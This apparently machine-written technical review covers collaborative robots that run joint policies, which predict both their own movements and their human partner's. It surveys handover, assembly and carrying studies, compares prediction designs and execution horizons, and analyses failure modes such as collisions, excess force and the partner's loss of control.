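# Safety and control of robots that predict both their own and their human partner's actions

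## What a joint policy is and what the partner needs from it

A collaborative robot works on a task with a person, in the same space and at the same time. This person is the robot's partner, whereas a supervisor only watches. Most research concerns handovers, in which the robot or the partner passes an object to the other; joint assembly, in which each does some of the steps and the robot often fetches tools and parts while the partner works; and carrying, in which both hold and move the same object.

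Real jobs mix these. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had people build a radio with a robot arm. The job took about five and a half minutes, and the robot took part in ten handovers and did two assembly steps of its own. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (2019) calls carrying special because the object connects the two bodies throughout, so the robot has to track its co-worker's state and intention continuously.

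Some of these robots now run a joint policy, a program that predicts both the partner's and the robot's movements but carries out only the robot's. When the prediction is right, the robot is already moving the right way before the partner has to push. A wrong prediction may make the robot offer a tool too early, pull a shared load the wrong way or hit the partner's hand.

### How a policy produces movement

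A policy is the function that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in camera images, joint angles or the position of the carried object and outputs motion commands. Engineers train it, mostly by imitation learning or reinforcement learning, rather than writing its rules by hand.

In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce recorded examples. Xu and colleagues used 100 demonstrations in which one person sat at the table as the collaborator and a second person steered the robot arm. Human-human demonstrations, which are recordings of two people doing the task together, are the natural data for a joint policy. *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2026) used recordings of 31 pairs of people who carried a 27 kg stretcher-like object from opposite ends.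 Such data contain no examples of how someone moves when the other carrier is a robot, and the difference can be large. In *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2025), people who carried a stick with a robot whose top speed was 0.3 metres per second kept taking a step and then pausing for the robot to catch up.

Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The network tries out actions, usually in simulation, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that score well. In *COLA*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot this way to carry objects, with a moving support body standing in for the human carrier. The score rises when the robot matches the speed at the far end of the object. It falls when one end sits higher than the other, and when horizontal force builds up between the object and the stand-in. With the published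 weights, and assuming metres and newtons, a height difference of ten centimetres lowers the score as much as 500 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 50 kg mass. The trained robot may never pull that hard, but the weights the designer chooses determine how much force training will accept to reduce tilt. Du and colleagues report that the method reduced human effort in simulation, giving the reduction as 24.7% in one passage and 31.47% in another. However, the stand-in moved at randomly sampled speeds, so the robot never trained with a partner who was trying to reach a destination.

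Diffusion policies, which Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, adapted from image generators, are one way of producing the output. The network starts from a sequence of movements that is pure noise and refines it step by step until a usable sequence of actions remains. One step of refinement is

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

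Here $O$ is what the robot has sensed, $A^{k}$ is the action sequence with $k$ refinement steps left, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise remaining in that sequence. The last term adds a little fresh noise, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the step size. Engineers train the network by adding known noise to demonstrated action sequences and having it estimate that noise. Chi and colleagues ran ten refinement steps in about a tenth of a second on a real robot.

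People do the same task in different ways. If half the recorded pairs went left round an obstacle and half went right, a network that minimises its average error may predict a path down the middle, into the obstacle. Chi and colleagues tested a policy on a similar case, in which a robot could approach a T-shaped block from the left or the right. The policy learned both approaches about equally well and stuck to one within each run, but which one it took depended partly on the random noise it started from. This is harmless when the robot works alone, but a partner holding the other end of a load can't see that noise and may not know which way the robot will go.

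The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used chunks to teach a robot delicate tasks, such as opening a condiment cup, from about ten minutes of demonstrations. The length of the chunk is the prediction horizon. The robot carries out only the first part, the execution horizon, then senses and predicts again, repeating until the task ends. In the first tests by Xu and colleagues, the chunk had 16 steps and the robot carried out 8. At the ten steps per second of their demonstrations, the policy predicts 1.6 seconds ahead and the robot acts for 0.8 seconds, during which the policy cannot change its commands in response to the partner.

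### From follower to joint policy

For a long time, the robot followed its human partner. Under admittance control, a sensor at the robot's wrist measures the partner's push or pull, and the controller turns it into motion as if the robot were a cart whose mass and friction the engineer could choose. When the push ends, the robot slows to a stop. *A Sensorimotor Reinforcement Learning Framework for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2016) describes fixed roles, usually with the person leading, as the field's traditional assumption, and adds that even robots with some initiative were considered followers.

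A robot that moves only when someone pushes it is easy to understand, but the person does all the steering. The robot is also always late, because it can react only to a force that has already built up. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes an extreme case from a simulation of two humanoids carrying an object, in which the follower began to walk only after about 1.3 seconds and the leader fell over. A person has better balance than a simulated humanoid, but the robot would still lag.

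Predict-then-plan systems try to remove the lag by having one module infer what the partner intends and another plan the robot's motion to suit. The main controller in the 2025 stick-carrying study by Yang and Mavrogiannis works this way. It uses the velocities of both carriers and the position of the object to compute how likely the pair is to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. It then plans the robot's next few seconds, favouring movements that make progress and settle early which side the pair will take. The robot no longer waits for a push, and an engineer can inspect its guess because it is expressed as a number.

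The partner cannot see how the robot chooses its actions. Earlier robots treated a tug on the load as an order, but this one treats it as one piece of evidence among others, and the partner cannot tell how much it counted. Hand-designed pipelines also take considerable expertise to build and do not transfer easily to new tasks, as Xu and colleagues point out.

A joint policy predicts the partner's actions and plans the robot's together, rather than as separate steps. Ng's (2023) thesis, *Long-horizon prediction for human-robot collaboration*, moves from a network that predicts waypoints for the team to one that predicts the partner's actions and plans the robot's to go with them. Ng, Liu and Kennedy (2023), in *Diffusion Co-Policy for Synergistic Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, trained this second kind of network on human-human demonstrations and used it to carry a table with a real person.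 Wang, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2021), in *Co-GAIL*, had already trained a human policy and a robot policy side by side. Ng and colleagues report that the partner and robot adapted to each other and switched leadership, with few "wasteful interaction forces arising from dissent". These observations are qualitative, but a follower robot could not offer these benefits.

A drawback of a joint policy is that half of its output, the partner's actions, is only a prediction, though it has the same form as a command. The robot moves to fit that prediction, which the partner never sees. If the policy predicts that the partner will step back, the robot pushes forward at that moment, whether or not the partner does. When the lead can pass between robot and partner, the partner also can't be sure who is steering, which was clear with robots that only followed.

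Some learned assistants do not predict the person explicitly. Xu and colleagues used a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that maps camera images and a text instruction to robot actions. It outputs only the robot's movements, and anything it has learned about the partner's intention remains implicit in the network. It is not strictly a joint policy, but the partner faces the same difficulty with it.

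PROACT, a 2026 carrying system by Yang and Mavrogiannis, restores some of the compliance of older controllers. It predicts how a pair of people would move the object next, then adds a velocity from an admittance controller to the predicted velocity, so the partner can still push the robot off its course. In 108 trials with a storage container, PROACT cut mean interaction work, a measure of physical effort, by 59.2% compared with pure compliance, and by 20.4% compared with the same compliant controller under a hand-designed planner. These results are early, since all six users came from the researchers' own group, but they suggest that a robot can predict the pair's motion and still yield to its partner.

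### The table and the pillar

Suppose a person and a robot arm on a wheeled base are carrying a table across a room, and a pillar stands in the way. They can pass it on the left or the right, as long as they both choose the same side.

A 2025 study by Yang and Mavrogiannis tested a similar scene. Each of 24 participants carried a wooden stick with a wheeled robot past a single obstacle, three times with each of three controllers. The controller designed to settle early which side of the obstacle to pass on succeeded in 71 of 72 trials. The same planner without that feature succeeded in 64, and a controller that tracked a learned prediction of the object's path succeeded in 37. The last result is weak evidence against learned prediction in general, because the network sometimes output impossible orientations and the researchers could use only part of what it predicted.

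Four things can go wrong at the pillar. The most obvious is a collision, in which the table hits the pillar or the robot hits the partner. In the study, the two weaker controllers often drove straight for the goal and then tried to pass the obstacle on the opposite side from the partner, which led to collisions with it.

A robot can hurt its partner without a collision if it exerts too much force through the object they are carrying. If the robot pulls a table left while the partner pulls right, the table transmits the robot's force to the partner's wrists and back. A 50-gram stick, which the researchers chose to limit the load on the robot's arm, cannot show how severe this becomes with a table. The partner needs a limit on that force that does not depend on the policy, so that it holds even when the policy is wrong.

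The partner and robot can also mis-coordinate without contact, acting on incompatible plans while neither touches anything or pulls hard. With the two weaker controllers, the carried stick sometimes zigzagged on its way to the obstacle because the pair had not settled on a side, and one of the two tended to slow almost to a halt near the obstacle. Then someone gives way and the load gets through, but the pair has lost time and come close to a collision, and no log will record the near miss. The partner needed to know which side the robot would take a few steps earlier.

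A person's loss of control is harder to spot. Suppose a robot and its partner are carrying a heavy table, and the partner wants to go left because a child is playing on the right. The robot goes right and does not yield, so the partner goes along with it. Nothing collides, and because the partner gives in at once, there is little force or disagreement. One participant in the stick study described the plain planner, which succeeded 64 times out of 72, as "a bad teammate that only does what they think is right". Several participants did not know how to communicate with the robot, or whether it was taking any notice of them. Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that robots must make their internal state and coming actions clear, to keep users "informed, comfortable, and in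 control". In the example with the child, the partner needs not only this information but also a way to change the robot's course while there is still room to turn.

A success rate does not measure most of this. In the stick study, a trial counted as a success if the stick reached the goal, stayed level, stayed inside the work area and hit no obstacle. These criteria did not cover how hard the robot pulled or who chose the side. In the radio assembly, all 16 participants finished the task with both versions of the robot that Xu and colleagues tested. But the version that acted for 12 steps at a time and had a correction against false starts (assisting movements that begin before the partner is ready) bumped participants' hands 0.5 times per person on average, compared with 0.06 times for the version that acted for 4 steps. Asking participants would not have revealed this either, since none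 mentioned the bumps as a source of discomfort and 11 of the 16 preferred the version that caused more of them.

The four failures also need different fixes, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, a robot that yields to every push leaves the partner in full control, but the partner then has to make the effort that prediction should save. A robot that stops at the first touch will rarely hurt anyone, but it may leave the partner holding one end of the table beside the pillar, with no way to get the robot to try the other side.

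## Choosing what the policy predicts about the person

At the pillar, the robot has to choose its movement before it knows the partner's. Designers handle this in several ways, each of which trains the network to estimate a different probability. In the table below, $s$ is the situation the robot has sensed, including recent movement, $a^H$ is what the partner does next, and $a^R$ is what the robot does next.

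| What the network outputs | Probability it models | What an engineer can compare with the partner's real movement |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's movement, before the robot plans | $p(a^H \mid s)$ | One forecast |
| The partner's movement, given a robot plan | $p(a^H \mid s, a^R)$ | One forecast for each plan |
| Both movements together | $p(a^H, a^R \mid s)$ | The partner's half of the output, if the software keeps it |
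| The robot's movement, from forces or joint angles | $p(a^R \mid \text{force})$ | No forecast, only whether the partner's push dies away |
| The robot's movement, from cameras and other sensors | $p(a^R \mid s)$ | Nothing |

The product rule of probability connects these designs:

$$p(a^H, a^R \mid s) = p(a^H \mid s)\,p(a^R \mid s, a^H) = p(a^R \mid s)\,p(a^H \mid s, a^R)$$

The middle expression describes a robot that forecasts what the partner will do and plans around the forecast. The one on the right describes a robot that considers a plan and predicts how the partner would respond to it. In theory, both can be derived from the joint probability, but a trained joint policy usually gives only samples. To learn what the partner would do if the robot went right, an engineer would have to draw many samples and keep those in which the robot goes right, and there may be none.

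### Forecasting the partner, then planning

A predict-then-plan system models $p(a^H \mid s)$ and holds the forecast fixed while the robot plans. *InteRACT* (Kedia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) describes almost all earlier forecasting systems for shared manipulation as working this way, and objects that the person's action can depend on the robot's. For example, a shelf might hold two objects, one for the person and one for the robot. If the forecast gives the person an equal chance of reaching for either, the robot may conclude that neither is safe to reach for, even though the person would take whichever one the robot left.

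The pillar poses the same problem. A forecast of 50% left and 50% right gives the robot no reason to commit to either side, so it slows down, and a partner who was waiting for a sign from the robot slows down too.

This design is still the easiest to check. The software can log each forecast and compare it a second later with where the partner went. Over many runs, an engineer can test whether the partner goes left in 70% of the cases where the forecast gave a 70% chance of going left. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the robot's own movement may have changed the partner's mind after the forecast.

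### Forecasting the partner's response to a plan

InteRACT models $p(a^H \mid s, a^R)$. Its network takes in one second of the person's and robot's past movement and the position the robot's gripper is about to reach. It predicts the person's upper-body pose over the next second, as nine joint positions at each of 15 moments. A planner could run the network once for each candidate plan and choose a plan by comparing the predicted outcomes.

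Training such a network requires recordings of people responding to robots, and these are scarce. Kedia and colleagues therefore trained it first on recordings of people, including 270 episodes of about half a minute each in which pairs did kitchen tasks together. Here, the second person's pose one second later stood in for the robot's plan. They then trained it on 217 short episodes in which a person worked beside a robot arm that an operator steered with their own hand. The system had recorded the operator's body as well as the robot's, so they could add a term to the training loss that pushed the network's internal representation of a robot pose towards its representation of the matching human pose.

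The forecasts that took the robot's plan into account had lower errors than those that did not in all three human-human tasks and all three human-robot tasks. A network trained only on the human-robot episodes did clearly worse, which suggests that human-human data help even when one partner will be a robot. However, these errors were measured on recordings, and the human-robot test set contained only about 22 episodes, roughly a tenth of the total. Kedia and colleagues left live planning for later work.

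Live planning would raise a problem that does not show up in the recordings. In one of the tasks, the person and the robot both use a cart, and whoever moves second has to wait. The operator could see the person and moved the robot in only when the person had not started. The recordings therefore contain many cases in which the robot went and the person waited, partly because the operator chose those moments. A planner that infers from these cases that the person will wait whenever the robot goes may send the robot in at a moment the operator would have avoided. The network has learned what people do when they see the robot go at moments an operator chose, but the planner needs to predict what they would do if it sent the robot in at any time.

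This design gives safety engineers the most specific record. For each robot movement, the log can include the partner's response that the plan relied on. Engineers can also count how often the robot chose a plan that worked only if the partner yielded, which they cannot do with a single forecast.

### Predicting both at once: Co-GAIL

Wang and colleagues designed Co-GAIL to model $p(a^H, a^R \mid s)$ and to train the robot with a simulated partner that reacts to it. One network outputs an action for the human and one for the robot. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these pairs of actions from those recorded from pairs of people, while the first network learns to generate pairs that the discriminator can't distinguish from the recorded ones.

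That alone worked poorly, because people in the same situation do different things for reasons that no sensor detects. Wang and colleagues therefore added a strategy code $z$ to the network's input. Its two numbers, each between −1 and 1, represent how this person is approaching the task. A third network, called the recognition network $\psi$, estimates the code from the recent history $h_t$ of the scene and the person's last action.

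Two extra terms in the training score prevent the networks from ignoring the code:

$$L_z = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \psi(h) - z \rVert \qquad\qquad L_a = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi^H(s_t, \psi(h_t)) - a^H_t \rVert$$

For $L_z$, the training program picks a code, lets the simulated person act on it, and penalises the networks if $\psi$ cannot recover the code from the movement. Without this term, the simulated person could behave in the most common way whatever the code was. $L_a$ works on real recordings. The recognition network assigns a code to a recorded stretch of movement, and the human half of the policy, $\pi^H$, has to reproduce from that code what the person really did. Without $L_a$, the recognition network tends to give rare behaviour the same code as common behaviour. The whole training objective is

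$$\min_{\pi,\psi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\log(1-D)] + \lambda_1 L_z + \lambda_2 L_a$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate that a pair of actions came from people, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of the added terms.

When a real person takes over, the program discards the human half of each predicted action. At each step, the recognition network updates the code based on the person's behavior, and the policy uses the code to choose the robot's half. The policy gives each number in its output a separate normal distribution, so only the scene and the code link the two halves of an action. If the code is wrong, the robot's action will suit a different person.

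Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks. One was a two-dimensional game in which one player opens a locked room and the other fetches the treasure. Another was a handover to a robot arm. In the third, either the person or the robot could open a drawer while the other dropped an object in. Four people did each task 20 times with each method through a control interface. The table gives success rates averaged over the four people.

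| Method | Fetching game | Handover | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot policy only, copied from recordings | 63% | 29% | 10% |
| Both policies trained together, no code | 53% | 33% | 29% |
| With the code and $L_z$ | 64% | 59% | 41% |
| With the code, $L_z$ and $L_a$ (Co-GAIL) | 89% | 73% | 61% |

Four people are too few to measure the size of the benefit precisely, and at the drawer even the best method failed in about two trials out of five. The differences between people are perhaps more useful. In the handover, the method without $L_a$ succeeded in 90% of one person's trials and 25% of another's. The first person handed the object over in the small region that this method had learned best. Co-GAIL succeeded in 70% to 75% of trials with each of the four people. A robot can have a good average success rate and still work badly with a few people, and $L_a$ seems to help because it makes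 the training cover less common behaviour.

The same experiments show that a joint policy's success with the partner it predicts is a poor guide to how it will do with anyone else. The researchers tested each robot policy with its own simulated human and against recordings of real people that it had not seen in training. In the handover, the method with no code succeeded 99% of the time with its simulated human, but only 24% of the time against the recordings. Co-GAIL had the lowest score with its own simulated human, 81%, and the highest against the recordings, 44%.

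An engineer can monitor two signals in Co-GAIL, the strategy code and the predicted human action. The strategy code is available at run time, and codes for the same strategy tended to cluster together, but the code is two numbers with no fixed meaning, so it is hard to set an alarm on. The predicted human action is easier to use. The published system discards it, but a builder could keep computing it with little extra processing and compare it with what the person does. Co-GAIL also required the designer to assign leader and follower in advance, so its training did not cover a partner who wanted to take over halfway.

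### Predicting both at once: Diffusion Co-Policy

*It Takes Two* (2022), the table-carrying work, took a different approach to the joint probability by predicting where the team as a whole would go. Its recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, learned from human demonstrations to generate a range of likely paths for the pair. The robot followed one path briefly, then predicted again. In a user study, this planner did better on task measures than RRT, a standard planner that searches for a path by random sampling, and people were significantly more likely to think it was human. In the real-robot demonstration, the partner steered a second robot remotely instead of holding the table.

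Diffusion Co-Policy, by Ng and colleagues, predicts the actions of both carriers instead of a path for the team, which doesn't specify what each carrier should do to produce it. The model is a diffusion model built on a transformer, a type of network that relates every element of a sequence to the others. It learned from recordings of two people carrying a table, and its input includes the person's past actions. Each step of its output contains one action for the person and one for the robot.

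Producing a whole sequence at once matters for carrying because a network that chose a new action at every step could lean left, then right, then left again, copying a different pair from the recordings each time. Ng had also tried mixture density models, which represent several possible actions as overlapping bell curves. They captured the variety in the recordings but did not predict the sequences accurately.

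Ng and colleagues report that the diffusion model outperformed other learned methods at carrying a table with a person, in simulation and in a real environment. That makes the model the closest precedent for the robot at the pillar.

The joint probability also has a weakness that is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose that half of the recorded pairs passed the pillar on the left and half on the right, and that no pair ever split up. A network that has learned this perfectly gives

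$$p(\text{left},\text{left}) = p(\text{right},\text{right}) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad p(\text{left},\text{right}) = p(\text{right},\text{left}) = 0$$

The robot randomly draws one pair of actions, say left for both, and starts to go left. The partner doesn't see the draw, so it has no effect on which side they choose. If they are equally likely to choose either side, the two start off towards opposite sides half the time, even though the network gives that outcome zero probability.

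The pair recovers at the next prediction, which takes into account the partner's first movement to the right and gives a low probability to both going left. A joint policy therefore depends heavily on how soon it predicts again and on how clearly the partner's first movement shows which way they mean to go.

This output gives more to check against than Co-GAIL's code, because each sequence specifies what the partner should be doing at each moment, in the same units as the recordings. But a single sequence is a weak standard. If the sampled sequence has the partner going left but half of all samples would have them going right, a partner who goes right has done nothing unusual. An engineer would need to draw several sequences and check whether the partner's movement is close to any of them. Even then, a partner who matches a sequence other than the one the robot is following is still at odds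 with what the robot is doing now.

### Reading the partner through force

Two systems from 2025 use the load to infer how the robot should move, without forecasting the person's actions. In H2-COMPACT, Bethala, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted force sensors to the wrists of a humanoid robot. A diffusion model takes about a fifth of a second of readings and outputs a sequence of commands for the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds over the next fifth of a second. Only the first command in the sequence goes to a separate network that moves the legs.

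The training data came from pairs of people carrying a box loaded with up to 4 kg. One person led, and the other followed blindfolded. In the tests, three people each led the robot ten times in each of two settings. Three human pairs, also with a blindfolded follower, served as the comparison.

| Average per run | Human follower | Humanoid follower |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 23.8 s | 51.5 s |
| Force at the follower's hands | 17.4 N | 16.2 N |
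| Difference in speed between leader and follower | 0.165 m/s | 0.143 m/s |
| Difference in path between leader and follower | 11.1 cm | 12.9 cm |

Bethala and colleagues conclude that the robot was on par with a human follower and attribute the longer time to the robot's top speed of 0.8 metres per second. But a leader who exerts 16.2 newtons for 51.5 seconds has pushed and pulled about twice as much in total as one who exerts 17.4 newtons for 23.8 seconds. The smaller speed difference is also less impressive than it looks, because both carriers were moving more slowly. If the routes were equally long, the difference nearly doubled as a share of walking speed.

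COLA, the humanoid that Du and colleagues trained with a simulated carrier, works without force sensors. A load or a push holds each joint slightly away from the controller's target angle, and the network learns to use these gaps as a measure of force. A teacher network first learned the task in simulation with access to the object's true position and speed. A student network then learned to copy the teacher's actions using the robot's own joint and balance readings.

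In simulation, the average horizontal force between the human stand-in and the object was 14.6 newtons when COLA followed and 12.3 when it also received a goal speed. With a variant that explicitly estimated the goal command, the force was 19.1 newtons and the two ends of the object differed in height by 10 centimetres on average, compared with 3 for COLA as a follower. Du and colleagues take this as support for learning the partner's intention implicitly. However, the variant also lacked the corrective network that COLA adds to its walking controller, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of explicit prediction. The forces were measured on the stand-in, so they do not show how much effort a person would need. The 23 participants in the user study rated videos of the robot and did not carry anything with it. They gave COLA 3.96 out of 5 for smoothness and the next best version 3.09.

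COLA follows a push on its hand or arm but braces against a push on its torso or legs. Bracing helps it keep its balance, but this response is unsafe for a partner who is caught between the robot and a wall and pushes on whatever part of it they can reach.

Neither network receives camera images, so neither robot can detect the pillar. When the robot follows, the partner has to steer both ends of the table around the pillar, but the robot makes no plan for the two of them that could turn out wrong. COLA can also lead at a commanded goal speed, and Du and colleagues show it leading a person as the two drag a cart up a slope. When it leads, the commanded course may conflict with the partner's.

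Engineers also have little to inspect, because neither system outputs a forecast of what the partner will do next. H2-COMPACT does infer a speed from the forces, which also serves as an estimate of what the partner wants. An engineer can check afterwards whether the force fell once the robot moved. If it did not, the robot may have misread the push, or it may have read it correctly but already been moving at top speed.

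### Leaving the person implicit

A policy that outputs only robot actions, such as the diffusion policy of Chi and colleagues or the radio assistant of Xu and colleagues, models $p(a^R \mid s)$. It can still react to the partner because the partner's hands appear in the camera images.

In principle, its movements need not differ from those of a joint policy. Adding up the joint probability over everything the partner might do gives

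$$p(a^R \mid s) = \sum_{a^H} p(a^H, a^R \mid s)$$

and a joint policy that samples both halves and discards the partner's draws the robot's action from exactly this distribution. If both networks had learned the same recordings perfectly, a partner could not tell the two robots apart. Predicting the person has to earn its place elsewhere, either by making the training work better or by giving the engineer something to check.

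Co-GAIL offers some evidence that predicting the person's actions helps training. The full method succeeded at the drawer task 61% of the time, compared with 10% for a policy that treated the person as part of the environment. But that policy only copied recordings, while the full method practised with a simulated person who reacted to it, so the practice may explain much of the gap.

A stronger reason to have the policy predict the partner's actions is that engineers can then check what it expected the partner to do. When a robot-only policy offers a tool too early, the log records the movement and the camera images, but not whether the network had estimated that the partner was ready. An engineer can run a separate forecast of the partner to detect unusual behavior, but this can't show what the policy assumed because the policy doesn't use that forecast.

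Much of the recent work has moved away from explicitly forecasting the person. COLA and the radio assistant model the person only implicitly, and PROACT, a 2026 carrying system, predicts the object's motion. Predicting the object may be a fair compromise for a table, because the robot can measure where the table went and compare that with the prediction. But this comparison would not reveal that the partner's hands had moved to the edge nearest the pillar.

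### When one of the two people becomes a robot

A joint policy trained on recordings of human pairs learns how a person moves with another person. It then has to predict how a person moves with a robot, which is likely to be different for several reasons.

The most obvious difference is speed. People in the stick study had to pause for their slow robot, but two people carrying a table rarely have to pause for each other, so a network trained on pairs of people has few examples of such pauses to learn from. It may wrongly predict that a waiting partner wants to stop, and slow the robot further.

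A person may tug sharply at a table to signal another person to hurry. The same tug may upset the balance of a robot that is close to the limit of the force it can handle. Bethala and colleagues trained their humanoid's legs to cope with vertical forces of up to 15 newtons at each wrist, about the weight of a 1.5 kg mass. A partner who has learned that a sharp tug can unbalance the robot will tug more gently than anyone in the recordings did.

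The human partner also gets different cues from a robot than from another person. People who carry furniture together can watch each other's faces and shoulders. A robot arm on a wheeled base has neither, so the partner learns later which way it is about to turn. The network learned from people who could see the turn coming, so it will tend to predict that the partner responds sooner than they can. The blindfold in the H2-COMPACT recordings dealt well with the robot's limited senses, because it restricted the human follower to what the robot would feel. It did not address the change for the leader, who carried a box with a robot instead of a person in the tests.

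InteRACT's second stage of training uses a robot that a person steers, which corrects for the robot's shape and way of moving. However, a human still makes the robot's decisions, and the 217 episodes, which last 3 to 15 seconds each, total less than an hour.

Some newer methods avoid paired recordings. *Coordinated Diffusion* (2026) produces joint behaviour in robot arms from recordings of one arm at a time. Half of the recordings show the arm picking up a cube, and half show it moving out of the way. The robots in *HA-DiPO* (2026) learn to carry objects together from a reward, without demonstrations. Both methods coordinate only robots, and the designer controls every robot, so neither provides the missing information about how a person behaves when working with a robot.

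The mismatch also affects a check that makes explicit prediction attractive, comparing the partner's predicted actions with their observed ones. If the policy learned to predict the partner from data on human pairs, a cooperative partner who walks slowly because the robot is slow will deviate from the prediction at almost every step. An alarm with a threshold set on human-human data would then go off constantly, and raising the threshold enough to prevent this might make the alarm miss a partner who has gone to the other side of the pillar. Setting the threshold requires recordings of people working with the robot that will be used, carrying the same load at the same speed as in use.

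## Setting how long the robot acts before it predicts again

A prediction about the partner starts going out of date as soon as the robot acts on it. A short execution horizon lets the robot react sooner to an unexpected movement, while a long one makes its motion smoother and commits it more firmly to its choices. Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how this affects a partner, having tested several horizons with a robot that hands people tools and parts.

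### How late the robot reacts

Their demonstrations have ten steps per second, but in most of the tests the robot carried out its actions 1.5 times faster, at 15 steps per second. Four steps then last about 0.27 seconds and 12 steps last 0.8 seconds. The network also needs 0.067 seconds to compute each new chunk. If the partner moves just after the camera has taken an image, the longest the policy can take to respond is

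$$t_{\max} = s\,\Delta t + \delta$$

where $s$ is the number of steps in the execution horizon, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $\delta$ is the computing time. This comes to 0.33 seconds for four steps and 0.87 seconds for 12. A robot carrying a table at 0.3 metres per second, the top speed in the stick study, would travel 10 or 26 centimetres before its commands could change. A safety system that enforces a protective distance may stop the robot sooner, but it can't take the table round the other side of the pillar.

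The real delay is longer than the model's prediction time alone. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) measures it from when the camera takes an image to when the command is sent, and notes that it varies with network traffic and processor load. Engineers should therefore measure the slow cases as well as the average.

Xu and colleagues chose the faster speed after comparing two models on two tasks. In the first task, the person places coloured blocks and the robot adds matching ones. In the second, the person bolts a seat and a back to a small chair, and the robot has to work out which part the person has started on and hand over the right bolts and screwdriver. One model, a diffusion transformer, was trained only on demonstrations of the task. The other, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model pretrained for general manipulation. With both models, the robot carried out 8 of the 16 predicted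 steps. The table shows averages over ten runs with a person who was not in the training data. Mistakes are errors the robot recovered from by itself, and failures are errors after which a person had to reset it.

| Model and speed | Blocks: completed | Blocks: time | Chair: completed | Chair: time | Chair: mistakes | Chair: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion transformer | 95% | 120 s | 50% | 318 s | 6.2 | 0.9 |
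| Diffusion transformer, 1.5× | 100% | 84 s | 50% | 275 s | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| π0.5 | 100% | 71 s | 100% | 121 s | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, 1.5× | 100% | 63 s | 100% | 125 s | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The diffusion transformer could build the chair in only one of the two possible orders, although the training data contained both equally often. With π0.5, the extra speed saved time on the block task, where the person has to wait for the robot, but not on the chair task, where the robot fetches things while the person works.

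General pretraining seems to have helped more with handling objects than with interacting with people. In the radio task, π0.5 made no manipulation errors after 20 demonstrations, but it needed up to 60 to learn the handovers reliably.

### Why the shortest horizon is not always best

A robot that predicts more often can switch strategies more often. *SEAM* (2026) explains that each chunk starts from fresh random noise, so consecutive chunks can follow incompatible strategies even when the scene has hardly changed. With a four-step horizon at 15 steps per second, the robot at the pillar could switch sides almost four times a second while both sides looked equally good. *IntentVLA* traces the same problem to policies that receive only the current image, and gives the network a short visual history so that it can keep to one intention.

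Even without such switches, the motion can be jerky where one chunk meets the next. Xu and colleagues recorded ten handovers at each horizon and found noticeably less jerk at longer horizons.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, describe the trade-off with a simple model. Suppose a task takes $L$ steps, each switch between chunks costs $\delta^c$, and the error within a chunk of $e$ executed steps grows as $k e \log e$. The total loss is then

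$$\mathcal{L}(e) = \frac{L}{e}\left(\delta^c + k e\log e\right) = \frac{L\delta^c}{e} + Lk\log e$$

which is smallest at about $e = \delta^c / k$. Costly switches favour a longer horizon, and predictions that go wrong quickly favour a shorter one. A partner who moves unpredictably raises $k$. The formula shows only that a best value exists, since nobody knows $\delta^c$ or $k$ in advance, but π0.5 behaved in this way in the researchers' simulated tasks. Its success rate first rose with the execution horizon and then fell. They also found that all the actions in a chunk drew on the same parts of the camera image, which describes the scene less and less accurately as the chunk goes on.

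The best horizon can differ even between two versions of one policy. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pick cubes from a conveyor belt. A version saved early in training did best with a horizon of 5 steps, and a later version did best with 15. The later version barely moved during the first steps of each chunk. If it predicted again too soon, it saw almost the same scene and planned the same slow start, so it stayed almost still. A partner waiting with an outstretched hand would find such a robot unresponsive, even though it was making new predictions many times a second.

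Computing time limits how short the horizon can be. If the robot stops while the network computes, a shorter horizon means more stops. On the conveyor with a ten-step horizon, policies that stopped to compute succeeded in 20% of trials, while methods that computed the next chunk during the current one succeeded in 60% to 75%. With these methods, however, *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that the robot continues with actions from the previous chunk until the new one is ready. *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts that this delay will grow as models get larger and run on remote computers. A network that takes 0.3 seconds cannot support a four-step horizon at 15 steps per second, because the robot finishes the four steps before the next chunk arrives.

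*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) therefore introduces real-time chunking, which starts computing each new chunk early enough that the robot always has an action available. It also fits the new chunk to the part of the old one that it overlaps, which prevents sudden jumps. In the conveyor tests, it matched a method with a shorter delay. However, *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) stresses that an unbroken stream of actions does not make a robot reactive. Continuity may be a drawback when the robot works with a partner, because a chunk that has to fit the last one will tend to keep the robot on the same side of the pillar after the partner has chosen the other side.

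### How a policy learns to start too early

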